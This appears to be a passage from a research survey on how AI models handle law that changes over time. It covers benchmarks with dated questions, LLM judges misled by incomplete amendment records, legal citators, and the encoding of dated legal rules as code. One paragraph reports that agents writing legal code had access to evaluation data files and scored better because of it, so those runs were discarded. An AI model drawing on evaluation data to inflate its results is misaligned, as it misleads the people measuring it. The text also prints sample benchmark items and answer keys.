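| When do the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to CV-screening systems? | 1 December 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Trust the newest page |
| Same question | 10 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Treat a signed act as in force |
| Same question | 5 December 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Rely on the Act as first published |
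| Does that start depend on the Commission confirming that standards are ready? | 5 December 2026 | No | Read the proposal, not the law |
| Does the AI Act ban selling a system designed to make non-consensual intimate images? | 1 November 2026 | Not yet | Treat "in force" as "applicable" |
| Same question | 5 December 2026 | Yes | Assume that the Omnibus only delayed things |
| When did the rules for general-purpose models start to apply? | 5 December 2026 | 2 August 2025 | Assume that the Omnibus moved every date |
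| May federal officials apply the 1996 definition of marriage? | 1 March 2018 | No | Read the US Code alone |
| Is *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) still good law? | 1 March 1990 | Yes | Remember only that a court overruled it |
| Same question | 1 March 1992 | No, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled it | Read the old judgment alone |
| Does following an AI Act code of practice give a presumption of conformity? | 5 December 2026 | No | Treat all official documents alike |

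Averaging over single answers would be misleading. On the three questions about CV screening, a model that knew only the original Act would score two out of three without ever having heard of the Omnibus. The benchmark should therefore give credit only if a model answers correctly on every date in a group. If a guesser is right with probability *p* on each of *k* dates, it earns that credit with probability

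pᵏ

so four yes/no questions leave it a 1 in 16 chance.

Test designers should select bills when they are introduced and keep the ones that later fail, as most do in the US Congress. If the designers worked backwards from current law, every proposal in the test would have passed, and a model that assumed every proposal would become law would look well informed.

For agents with search, the designers would also have to control which sources the agent can find. An agent that searches today's web to answer a question set in December 2025 will find pages about the July 2026 amendment and may rely on them. Each question would need its own collection of documents published by the date given. The collection should include the misleading ones: the news report that states a proposal as fact, the superseded timeline with the same title, and the recital with the old deadline. Asking about bills that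 are pending now would avoid having to reconstruct past sources, but the answer key would go out of date as soon as a legislature voted.

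## Checking whether a cited rule is still current

An answer can quote a provision accurately and still be wrong if a newer text had replaced that provision by the date of the facts. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to catch such errors. In a benchmark, the judge grades answers against an answer key, and its mistakes distort the published score. In a working product, the judge reviews an agent's answer before anyone relies on it, and it has no answer key, only the documents the agent found and perhaps an amendment record. If it misses an error there, a client can receive advice based on a repealed rule.

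### Can a model grade answers about old law?

Cymbler and colleagues avoided an LLM judge because they feared it would share the bias towards current law, and they criticise Prior and colleagues for using one. The German team's evidence for its judge is that it agreed with a lawyer, with a kappa of 0.75.

Cymbler and colleagues found that models make mistakes when answering from memory but seldom when given the right text. The same arguably applies to a model judge with a reference answer in its prompt, though they did not test judges.

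For the German figures, the lawyer graded answers to 48 questions, and the judge's scores differed from the lawyer's by 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. So one judge graded one benchmark much as one lawyer did. But the average also covers answers where the judge's memory doesn't contradict the reference answer, so it doesn't show how the judge grades when the two conflict.

The judge's weaker agreement with the lawyer on answers from memory and web search (a kappa of 0.59 to 0.64, against 0.73 to 0.81 for the date-filtered pipelines) fits the French team's worry. It could also be a side effect of the formula for kappa, which in its simplest form is

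kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 90% of answers. If each marks half the answers as correct, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If each marks only 10% as correct, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.44, even though the graders disagree no more often. Answers from memory mostly scored badly, which may be why their kappa is low.

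Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the disputed point directly in *Judging Against the Reference*, though with general knowledge rather than law. They asked 13 judge models to grade answers against a reference, then swapped the reference for a false one. For example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with either another goalkeeper or someone with no connection to football. A judge that follows the reference should accept any answer that matches it.

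Many judges did not follow the swapped reference answers. On science questions with unrelated swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would give. Plausible swaps, which are closer to confusing an old tax rate with a new one, lowered its accuracy by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 3 points. The judges' most common mistake was rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. A judge that did this in a tax benchmark would rely on the 25% from its training and reject a correct 33⅓%. Cymbler and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which the judge accepts a wrong 25%, but the cause is the same.

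The problem almost disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's own answer. It was also smaller for facts that change quickly, perhaps because models memorize those less strongly. Firmer instructions cut GPT-4o's loss on one set of questions from 37 points to 23, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 40.

So the French team's worry is justified for some judges and probably not for others. The risk should be greatest when an older model grades a question about a famous rule, and smallest when a recent model grades one about an obscure tariff. Lee and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the judge in the German study. A benchmark team could test its own judge by having it grade two answers to each question, one correct and one based on the wrong version of the rule, and counting the mistakes.

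For questions that need an explanation, a middle course is to have a model check each answer only against a list of single facts. This would leave less room for the model's own interpretation of the law. Cymbler and colleagues adapted their scoring from a Databricks benchmark that uses a model to check answers against such a list, but they replaced the model with pattern matching.

### A test built from internet standards

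An LLM judge that reviews answers is harder to evaluate because it may object to a wrong answer for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes judges that check whether a document is current from those that merely distrust old documents.

One evaluation used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards. RFCs aren't laws, but one RFC often replaces another, and the publisher's index lists every replacement with its date. That index is the answer key, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

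The team had learned the value of this from an earlier attempt with Indian rooftop-solar regulations, which had no consolidated record, so an AI pipeline extracted one. Human reviewers disagreed with the AI-built answer key on 18 of 60 cases and judged only 57% of the supposedly correct answers they checked to be correct. Shah and colleagues describe that study in an appendix and base no findings on it.

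The test has a clean answer key, but it is less realistic as a test of law because an RFC replaces another as a whole, on one date, for everyone. It therefore has no partial amendments, transitional provisions, or rules that are in force but not yet applicable. The judges also saw only titles, dates and short abstracts.

The test has four items for each of 48 replacements. For example, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312 in August 2011, one month after RFC 6312 appeared. Both are titled "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment". In each item, the question is which document specifies a given subject as of a given date, and the judge reviews an answer that cites one document.

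| Item | Date in the question | Document cited | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1 October 2026 | RFC 6312 | No, RFC 6342 had replaced it |
| Successor | 1 October 2026 | RFC 6342 | Yes |
| Earlier date | Before RFC 6342 existed | RFC 6312 | Yes |
| Decoy | After an update | An older RFC from another pair, such as RFC 6810, which RFC 8210 updated without replacing | Yes |

A judge that objects to every old document will catch the fault but wrongly reject the answer with the earlier date. In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also rejected 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on their date. The decoy reveals which judges flag any document that appears beside a newer one on the same subject.

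The judge must give a reason for each objection from a fixed list, which includes "replaced", "not yet published" and "content error". A fault counts as caught only if the judge states that the cited document had been replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised some objection to 22 of the 48 correct answers, which cited the successor, but never objected that the document was out of date. Counting every objection would have suggested that it wrongly rejects nearly half of current citations.

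Shah and colleagues also ran a baseline without a language model, a short program that looks up the cited document in the amendment record and flags it if the record lists a replacement by the date in the question. With a complete record, this lookup catches every fault and raises no false alarms. Four judges that received the relevant line of the complete record caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, so they did no better than the lookup.

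### When the record has a gap

Real amendment records are rarely complete; the British legislation website, for example, has a backlog. Shah and colleagues therefore deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record. For those 24, the record line in the prompt wrongly listed the old document as "in force", although the judge still had both documents. The lookup catches none of these errors.

The table shows how many of the 24 faults each judge caught, followed by how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged as out of date. The last four columns use the same damaged record and differ only in how the prompt presents it.

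| Judge | Texts, no record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 5 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

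Every judge did much worse with the damaged record than with no record. Gemini missed 22 of the 23 cases it had otherwise caught. In nearly all missed cases, the judge passed the answer without objection, so a user would have had no sign of a problem.

The line "no replacement recorded" is true, but judges who saw it still caught far fewer faults than they did from the texts alone. Rewording a tool's output more honestly is therefore not enough to prevent this.

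The result held when Shah and colleagues deleted another random set of 24 replacements, 12 of which were also in the original set. The number of catches fell from 22 to 4 for Gemini, 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, 19 to 12 for Claude and 17 to 0 for Gemma. Differences between judges are less certain, since Claude kept 10 of its 11 catches in the pilot, which used other deletions.

Trusting the record was not unreasonable, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it might have gaps. It also helped with the decoys, where the record was right. But it is worrying that the judges rarely mentioned the conflict between the record and the evidence. When Shah and colleagues later added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, while the other three used it on three or fewer. The original reply format therefore explains only why Gemini rarely mentioned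 the conflict.

These judges followed a faulty record, whereas many of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested ignored a faulty reference. This may be because most models firmly remember well-known scientific facts but probably remember little about whether RFC 6312 is current. Most legal provisions are more like the RFC in this respect, which suggests that reviewing judges will usually follow whatever record they get.

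### What the warning restored

Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude returned to about their text-only level when warned that the record omits some replacements. Presenting the record as an unverified note from an automated tagger had about the same effect, though Gemini recovered a little less. The improvement is statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude recovered 7 of the 8 catches it had lost, but 8 is too few for the improvement to be significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered at most 5 of the 13 it had lost.

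The false alarms also returned with the warning. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 decoys and Gemini flagged 6, as many as each had without a record. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, since weighing the two against each other in each case would have kept some of the record's benefit.

The models relied on how similar two documents looked. Every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as its update, and they often missed replacements whose title had changed. Gemma caught 29 of 33 replacements with near-identical titles but only 2 of 15 with different ones, while Claude caught 30 and 7. This shortcut works fairly well for RFCs, which tend to repeat the title and abstract of the document they replace. It would work badly in law, where an amending act often looks nothing like the statute it changes, and an amended statute usually stays in force.

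### Designing a checker for an incomplete record

The safest design checks the record in ordinary code and doesn't show it to the judge. If the record lists a replacement, the program flags the citation without calling a model. Otherwise, it sends the texts to the judge without a status line, since "in force" would be a guess.

The lookup would catch the 24 faults whose replacement is still in the record, and each judge would add those it caught from the texts alone among the other 24. Together, based on the published counts, they would catch an estimated 47 of 48 faults with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. With the damaged record in the prompt, Gemini caught 25, GPT-5.5 and Claude 33 each, and Gemma 23.

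However, the judge also wrongly flags some documents that have been amended but not replaced. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 citations, including 20 to replaced documents that are missing from the record and 200 to amended documents that are still in force. At Gemini's text-only rates, the judge would correctly flag about 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 25 of the 200. A person would then have 44 flags to check, which seems worthwhile in legal work but would not be if the record had almost no gaps.

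Shah and colleagues always supplied the newer document, but a real checker has to find it. If the record doesn't list a replacement, a search tool built on that record may also miss the new text, leaving the judge nothing to compare. The checker should therefore search for newer texts on the same subject even when the record shows no change.

Shah and colleagues also deleted entries at random, whereas real records are most likely to be missing recent amendments. If a record gives the date of its last update, the program can treat the law's status after that date as unknown and check the official gazette for that period.

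Builders can measure how much their judge depends on the record by deleting known entries and rerunning the judge on the affected answers. Shah and colleagues have released the code for this, and testing one judge takes about 1,200 model calls. The deletions are necessary because every judge looks excellent when the record is complete.

### Commercial citators

For US case law, the closest equivalent to an amendment record is a *citator*, a database that shows how later courts have treated a decision. Lawyers mainly use Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Thomson Reuters' Westlaw), and BCite (Bloomberg Law). *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) explains that legal editors classify this treatment, for instance as "overruled" or "criticized", and that coloured flags warn the reader.

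The main independent evidence on their accuracy is a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer, a law librarian. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), Hellyer took 73 decisions that a federal appeals court published in January 1984, and collected 357 later citations of them that at least one citator had labelled negative. Hellyer then read the citing opinions to see which labels were right. (Filevine sells a competing product, but its account of the study matches the others.)

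LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019), a review of a study of the citators Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, reports that all three agreed the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 cases. Shepard's missed or mislabelled 33% of the relationships, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026).

Many of these errors would do little harm, such as a label of "criticized" where "not followed" would be more accurate. Others were serious. The sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator mislabelled at least one of the relevant citations, and one citator got three of the four cases wrong.

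The study is eight years old, so the products may have improved. It also relies on one person's reading of the opinions, and it can't count negative treatment that all three citators missed. The vendors' own studies don't make up for these limitations. LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* compares how much analysis the two services provide, not how often they are right.

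A citator that misses an overruling leaves the same kind of gap as a deleted RFC entry. A judge will probably accept an agent's report of "no negative treatment found", although Shah and colleagues didn't test citators.

### Language models as citators

Demir and Canbaz tested whether language models could do the editors' job on 239 of Hellyer's citations. Each model read the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case and chose one of five broad labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 79.1% correct, but a model that always chose the most common label, "limited or distinguished", would have been right about 65% of the time. Gemini recognised 21 of the 30 precedents that a later court had invalidated. The researchers had already found the later decisions and the relevant paragraphs, which is a large part of a citator's work.

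Filevine launched an AI citator in 2026. A lawyer highlights a passage in an opinion, and the software looks for later decisions that undercut it, both by following citations and by searching for similar reasoning. The similarity search could find a conflict between two decisions that never cite each other, which an ordinary citator would miss. Filevine has published no independent test of the tool's accuracy, and the tool doesn't yet cover statutes or regulations. Filevine's product manager told Legal Tech Monitor that a lawyer who checks one passage might not learn that a higher court reversed the decision on another point.

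Other tools check whether citations are real and accurate. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested such tools on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from appeal briefs into which the researchers had inserted errors. A GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its flags were false.

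Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, found that models caught 93% to 100% of citations to the wrong case but only 37% to 61% of wrong page references in court opinions. Telling the models to check the cited page made them catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, much as the warning did for the RFC judges.

Neither study measures whether the cited authority is still good law. Liu and colleagues sort errors into five types: invented cases, mismatched names, wrong pages, altered quotations and misstated holdings. A 1992 brief that cited *Booth v. Maryland* with the right page and an exact quotation would pass all five checks, even though the Supreme Court had overruled the case in 1991.

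## Turning dated rules into code

An agent can cite the current law and still get the answer wrong by misapplying it to the facts. *Rules as code* means writing legal rules as programs that take facts and compute an outcome, such as the tax a company owes or whether it counts as small. Whoever writes the program has to decide which date the rule depends on, make that date an input, and specify what happens before and after each change to the rule.

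### How programs store dates

The simplest method keeps amounts apart from formulas. OpenFisca, an open-source package for tax and benefit rules that began in France, stores each amount in a file with the dates from which its values hold. For the French corporate tax rate that smaller companies pay, such a file would look roughly like this:

```yaml
standard_rate:
  2018-01-01: 33.33%
  2019-01-01: 31%
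  2020-01-01: 28%
  2021-01-01: 26.5%
  2022-01-01: 25%
```

Each value holds until the next one starts. The formula multiplies the profit by the rate the file gives for a date, so it works for every year. Programmers can also give a formula its own start date when a reform changes more than an amount. PolicyEngine grew out of OpenFisca's code and uses the same approach. According to Bae, its maintainers update many years of US tax rules by hand and compare the results with TAXSIM, a tax calculator that economists use.

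The file doesn't specify which date to look up, so the programmer still has to know that this tax depends on the day the financial year opens. The file also has only one timeline, so an editor who enters a mid-year change, such as the 2019 one for the largest companies, overwrites the old rate. The old rate then remains only in older copies of the program.

Catala, a programming language for law, puts the dates into the rules themselves. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed it so that each paragraph of a statute has its own matching piece of code, as their paper *Catala* (2021) explains. French housing-benefit rules in Catala look roughly like this, in English and simplified:

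```
scope HousingBenefit under condition
  current_date >= |2023-01-01| and current_date < |2023-10-01| :
    exception definition maximum_rent equals ...
```

The word "exception" reflects the language's underlying logic, in which a general rule applies unless an exception's condition holds. Statutes usually work the same way, so a transitional provision can be written as another exception with an end date.

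People have been writing law as programs for about half a century. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues translated the British Nationality Act into Prolog, a language in which the computer derives conclusions from rules the programmer states. *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025) lists a Canadian effort from 1987 and a more recent Prolog version of parts of US tax law. The French tax administration has calculated taxes with such a system since the 1990s, and its staff have to update it whenever the law changes. This work is expensive, so there is interest in having language models write the code. The US government's Direct File program for tax returns, for example, cost at least $16 million and took more than two years, according to *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026).

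### A transitional clause as a function

Bae's test, LexTemporis (November 2026), covers whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise (SME), a status that brings tax, financing and procurement benefits. On 1 January 2015, the main criterion became whether a company's three-year average revenue stays under its industry's ceiling. A company that outgrows the ceiling keeps its status for a three-year grace period, but only once.

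The 2014 decree that introduced this test also contained a transitional provision in its closing articles, which Korean lawyers call addenda. Companies that had been SMEs under the old rules stayed SMEs until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new ceilings. Under a second paragraph, these companies don't count as SMEs for the grace period.

A short Python function can express this:

```python
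def is_sme(day, revenue, ceiling, kept_by_addendum, grace_ends):
    if revenue <= ceiling:
        return True
    if kept_by_addendum:
        return day <= date(2018, 3, 31)
    return grace_ends is not None and day <= grace_ends
```

The input `kept_by_addendum` is true for a company that was an SME under the old rules and exceeded the new ceiling when it took effect. (The function leaves out a limit on total assets and the rules on ownership by larger groups.)

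For example, a company of this kind might have average revenue of 1.5 times the ceiling every year. It states its status in its annual report for each year, which it files the following March.

| Report for | Filed in | New ceiling alone | With the addendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | March 2016 | Not an SME | SME |
| 2016 | March 2017 | Not an SME | SME |
| 2017 | March 2018 | Not an SME | SME |
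| 2018 | March 2019 | Not an SME | Not an SME (disputed) |
| 2019 | March 2020 | Not an SME | Not an SME (disputed) |
| 2020 | March 2021 | Not an SME | Not an SME (disputed) |
| 2021 | March 2022 | Not an SME | Not an SME |

A program that knew only the current ceiling would be wrong about this company for the first three reports.

The `ceiling` input is also easy to get wrong, because Korean law fixes a company's status for a year at a time, starting each April for companies whose financial year ends in December. The government raised some ceilings in September 2025, and Bae found 44 companies with revenue between the old and new ceilings. None switched to SME status in the report for 2025, because their status had already been fixed in April under the old ceilings. A program that looked up the ceiling in force on the filing date would have misclassified them.

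### Grading against what companies disclosed

Most tests of legal code compare it with answers that a researcher worked out from the same law. If the researcher misread the law, a program with the same misreading gets full marks. Bae wanted answers from people who had no part in writing the rule, so he used the annual reports of Korean listed companies, which must state whether the company is an SME.

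LexTemporis contains 10,901 such statements from 1,677 companies for the financial years 2015 to 2023. Software extracted them from the reports, and a hand check of 183 found two errors. Bae then wrote a reference rule, a fuller version of the function above, and compared it with the disclosures. About 66% of the statements are "SME", so a program that always returned "SME" would get that score.

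| Rule | All years | 2015–2017 | Revenue within 20% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceilings and grace period | 87.8% | 83–86% | 73.5% |
| With the 2014 addendum | 88.9% | 89–90% | 75.7% |
| With the addendum and the once-only limit on grace | 89.1% | 89–90% | 76.8% |

The full rule agreed with the disclosures about five points more often while the addendum was in effect, but only 1.3 points more often over all nine years, so an average over a long period can easily hide a missing transitional clause.

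Using the wrong version of the ceilings mattered much less. Applying the 2025 ceilings to every earlier year changed 3.5% of the decisions on size and barely affected agreement with the disclosures (85.3% with the right ceilings, 85.8% with the wrong ones). A filter that picks the right version of the main text would therefore have fixed only the smaller problem here. The addendum is also hard to retrieve because Korea's consolidated texts keep every past addendum at the end of the law, including those that expired years ago.

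The reference rule still disagreed with 11% of the disclosures. Bae examined 60 of these cases and attributed about a third to the ownership rules that the program omits and about a quarter to grace periods that companies had used up before the data begin. This suggests that the disagreements came more from missing facts than from misreading the law, though Bae classified the cases without seeing ownership records.

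### Two readings of one paragraph

The disputed rows in the table come from two readings of the addendum's second paragraph. On a strict reading, a company that the addendum protected never gets the grace period, so it loses its status on 1 April 2018. On a generous reading, its three-year grace period starts when the addendum's protection ends. In the function, the generous reading changes one date, from 31 March 2018 to 31 March 2021.

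Bae, who isn't a lawyer, had chosen the strict reading. The two readings give different results for 189 statements by 78 companies, and the disclosures matched the strict reading in 130 of those statements. Counting by company is fairer because each one files several similar reports. By that count, 51 companies mostly followed the strict reading, 26 mostly followed the generous one, and one was tied.

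The wording of the reports also supports the strict reading. Six companies stated when their SME status ended, and all six dates fit that reading. Nine companies claimed SME status in all three disputed years, but eight of them had repeated their sentence from the 2017 report word for word, which looks more like habit than a legal opinion. A practising lawyer whom Bae consulted also preferred the strict reading. No court or ministry has decided the question.

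The disclosures record what companies believed about the law, and a court could rule that they were all wrong. Bae argues that the disclosures should still be taken seriously because a company that gives up SME status acts against its own interest, so it has probably thought about it. This seems right, although a cautious company might also give up a status it could have defended.

The result also depends heavily on accurate labels, because even a small error rate can change the outcome when there are only a few hundred cases. An audit found that about 2% of the labels in the first version were wrong. Before the corrections, the two readings had split the disclosures almost evenly, 113 to 104.

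The answer key also isn't fully independent of the rule. Bae chose when the grace period starts partly by checking which option fitted the disclosures better, and the choice raised agreement from 87.3% to 89.1%. To test for overfitting, Bae split the companies in half at random 1,000 times and made the choice using only one half, and the result was the same every time. This rules out a fluke in a few companies, but not a mistake that most Korean companies share.

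### When models write the rule

Bae also had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B write the function, giving them different selections of the law. The main comparison was between a fixed list of three provisions in the right version and a larger bundle. A program assembled the bundle by following references from one provision to the next and adding addenda that still seemed to be in effect.

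A difference counted only if at least three of the four models showed it. None of the 14 comparisons met that standard. In eight of them the bundle did better for one or two models, and in the other six it did better for none.

The scores for Gemini show why the answer key matters:

| Law supplied to Gemini | Agreement with Bae's rule | Agreement with disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |
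| Fixed list | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Larger bundle | 98.9% | 89.0% |

The bundle led the list by 2.1 points when scored against Bae's rule, but by 0.6 when scored against the disclosures. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because wherever Bae's rule is wrong, copying it more faithfully lowers the score against the disclosures. But a researcher who had only the scores against Bae's rule would have concluded that the bundle helped more than three times as much as it did.

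The models differed partly because the function's inputs included whether the company had been an SME before 2015, which hints that an older regime existed. Gemini often used this input to start a grace period, which gives the same results as the addendum until the 2017 report. When Bae removed the input, Gemini's functions written from the fixed list agreed with the disclosures less often for the companies the addendum covered, falling from 78% to 51%. Opus rarely used the input this way, so it depended more on the text of the addendum. For the covered companies in 2015, its functions agreed with the disclosures 93.5% of the time with the bundle and 34.8% with the list.

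Bae discarded a first round of runs because the agents had worked inside the project's folder, and 33 of 78 logs mentioned files with evaluation data. In that round, a model with no law in its prompt named the correct revenue ceiling every time, compared with 60% of the time in an isolated folder. Anyone who tests agents on legal code should check the logs for mentions of evaluation files.

### Yearly amounts and judgement calls

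LexTemporis has two smaller comparison cases, where dates enter the law differently. The first is US income tax, with 2,000 invented returns for 2013 to 2022 and TAXSIM's results as the answer key. Dollar amounts matter a great deal here because the tax authority adjusts them for inflation every year. Using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns, with a median error of $151. Using the 2022 law for all earlier years changed it by at least 1% on 91%.

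The adjusted amounts appear in a notice called a Revenue Procedure, which comes out in the autumn before the year it governs. A program that takes the newest notice on 31 December therefore gets next year's amounts. Bae tested this rule on tax years 2013 to 2023 and found that it always picked the wrong notice, while reading the sentence in each notice that states which years it covers always picked the right one. Gemini hardly needed the notices because it had already learned the amounts. GPT-OSS 120B had not, and the functions it wrote came within 1% of the correct tax on 57% of returns with the notice and 31% without it.

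TAXSIM also had a dating error. Its 2023 calculation combined that year's basic deduction with the 2022 extra deduction for older taxpayers, and Bae dropped 2023 from the test.

The German case is about hospitals, which may perform certain operations only if they expect to do enough of them. The hospital forecasts its numbers, and the health insurers can reject the forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Bae compared a program that applies the thresholds with 7,845 decisions for 2021 to 2024. It agreed with 83% to 90% of them, depending on which case count it used. That is worse than a program that approves every hospital, which would agree with 92%. (The threshold program did catch at least 85% of the refusals, and the other one would catch none.)

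The difficult cases were hospitals below the threshold that had no formal exception. Insurers still let 34% of them operate in 2021 and between 64% and 71% in the next three years. The pandemic and changes to the review procedure probably both contributed. A program can encode the threshold and the steps of the procedure, but not the judgment of whether a doubt is justified.

### What other answer keys assume

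Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, used Catala code that lawyers and programmers had written for French benefits and taxes. They split it into 591 provisions and had models translate the legal text. GPT-4.1 wrote valid code 89% of the time after seeing 16 examples, and the best model with extra training reached 93%.

Valid code can still contain the wrong date. In one sample, the human-written version of a rule ended on 1 October 2023 and the model's ended on 31 December. Lorenzo and colleagues note that some dates, particularly end dates, don't appear in the text the model has to translate. A later act usually sets the end date, so it has to come from an amendment record.

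The scoring makes this hard to see. Lorenzo and colleagues measured how closely the code resembled the human version, without running it. One model lost points for writing "up to and including 30 April 2023" where the human had written "before 1 May 2023", though the two mean the same. But a wrong year changes only a character or two.

Tax returns allow a more direct test, because each return has a right answer. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models the complete inputs for 51 invented US returns for 2024 and asked for the finished forms. The best model in mid-2025 got 32% entirely right. One model showed newer-law bias when it calculated a health insurance credit with the official 2024 poverty line of $15,060, because the 2024 credit uses the 2023 figure of $14,580. The answer key comes from the tax software of Column Tax, the authors' company, so any mistake the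 company made in reading the law would also be in the key.

Han and colleagues used the same 51 returns to test whether models do better when they write a program first. Their system, Law&Order, has a model write one small function for each line of a tax form. It runs the functions on example returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and has the model rewrite any function whose result is off. The finished program then faces the TaxCalcBench returns, which the model hasn't seen. These are the shares of returns for 2025 with every line correct:

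| Model | No program, web search | Program, first attempt | Ordinary debugging | Line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

The paper's headline is that Law&Order got 100% where the best model alone got 66%. The larger lesson is that writing a program and then correcting it beat answering directly for every model with both scores, whichever way the model made the corrections. Neither way was reliably better. Line-by-line repair beat ordinary debugging only for GPT-5.5 on these returns, and on the returns for 2024 it did much worse for that model (35.3% against 72.5%). (The percentages also suggest 50 returns in the first column and 40 in the others, so the columns may not cover the same returns.)

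A perfect score here is weaker evidence than it sounds because the test returns run about 73% of the branches in the programs, the alternative paths the code can take depending on the facts. The untested branches are the kind that handle unusual cases, and a transitional clause would be one of those cases.

Han and colleagues also used formal proofs to compare 50 of Opus 5.5's functions with the reference code, and 43 were equivalent. Six of the other seven differed because of the model's mistakes. The seventh differed because of a mistake in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit when the instructions allow $200,000.

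Each Law&Order program covers one tax year. The published sample hard-codes the $40,000 cap on deductions for state and local taxes and mentions the year 2025 only in a comment. By law, the cap rises slightly each year and returns to $10,000 in 2030, so the function goes out of date every January. The system also doesn't have to choose between versions of the law, because it works from tax forms, which the tax authority reissues each year. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, forms aren't a direct translation of the law, so a program can match the form perfectly and still repeat any mistake the authority made in drafting it.

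Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, present Synedrion, a team of agents designed to write US tax functions without an answer key. One agent tests the programs by comparing similar taxpayers. For example, a blind taxpayer should never owe more than an otherwise identical sighted one, and the average rate on extra income should rise when the income crosses into a higher bracket. On the hardest task, the worst of ten programs that Synedrion produced with the small model GPT-4o-mini passed 45% of the final tests. Larger models of the time, prompted in the ordinary way, passed 9% to 15%.

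Such comparisons catch many errors in logic but almost none in dates. In the paper's worked example, the test checks that the rate rises around the 2021 bracket boundary of $40,525. A program that used the 2020 boundary of $40,125 would pass, since its rate also rises near $40,525. The final tests would catch the error, but their expected answers come from the researchers' own reading of the law for 2021 only.

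### Comparing programs with each other

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, look for disagreement and leave the right answer to lawyers. They had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes/no conditions joined by "and" and "or". Another model matched the conditions that mean the same thing in different trees. For each pair of trees, f and g, a solver then searched for facts x with

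f(x) ≠ g(x)

and reduced each result to the fewest conditions that force the disagreement. Finally, a model rewrote selected results as short stories about concrete cases for a lawyer to judge.

Trees that looked alike still gave different answers on many cases. The models split evenly on whether Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits police from using AI to sort people by race based on biometric data, and legal commentators also disagree.

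Given the two readings of the Korean addendum, the method would return a company that the addendum covers, with revenue above the ceiling, on a day between 1 April 2018 and 31 March 2021, which is the case to ask a lawyer about. However, nobody can measure how accurately the model matches conditions, and the method finds nothing if all the programs share the same mistake. Vernie and Grabmair didn't vary the date of the law, but the same search could compare a rule before and after an amendment and list the cases whose outcomes change.

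### Is writing the code already interpretation?

The case for code is strongest for dates. Two calls are enough to test the function above, one for 31 March 2018 and one for 1 April. If a language model answers in prose, someone has to ask it again for every case, and it may not reason the same way each time. Programs can also be checked against each other. Bae reports that a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator and exposed a rule that OpenFisca had left out. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that generated hundreds of thousands of test cases for Catala programs in under seven hours of computing time. A program also needs answers to questions that lawyers may never ask, such as which day is one month after 31 January. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a language based on Catala in which the programmer has to state how to round such dates.

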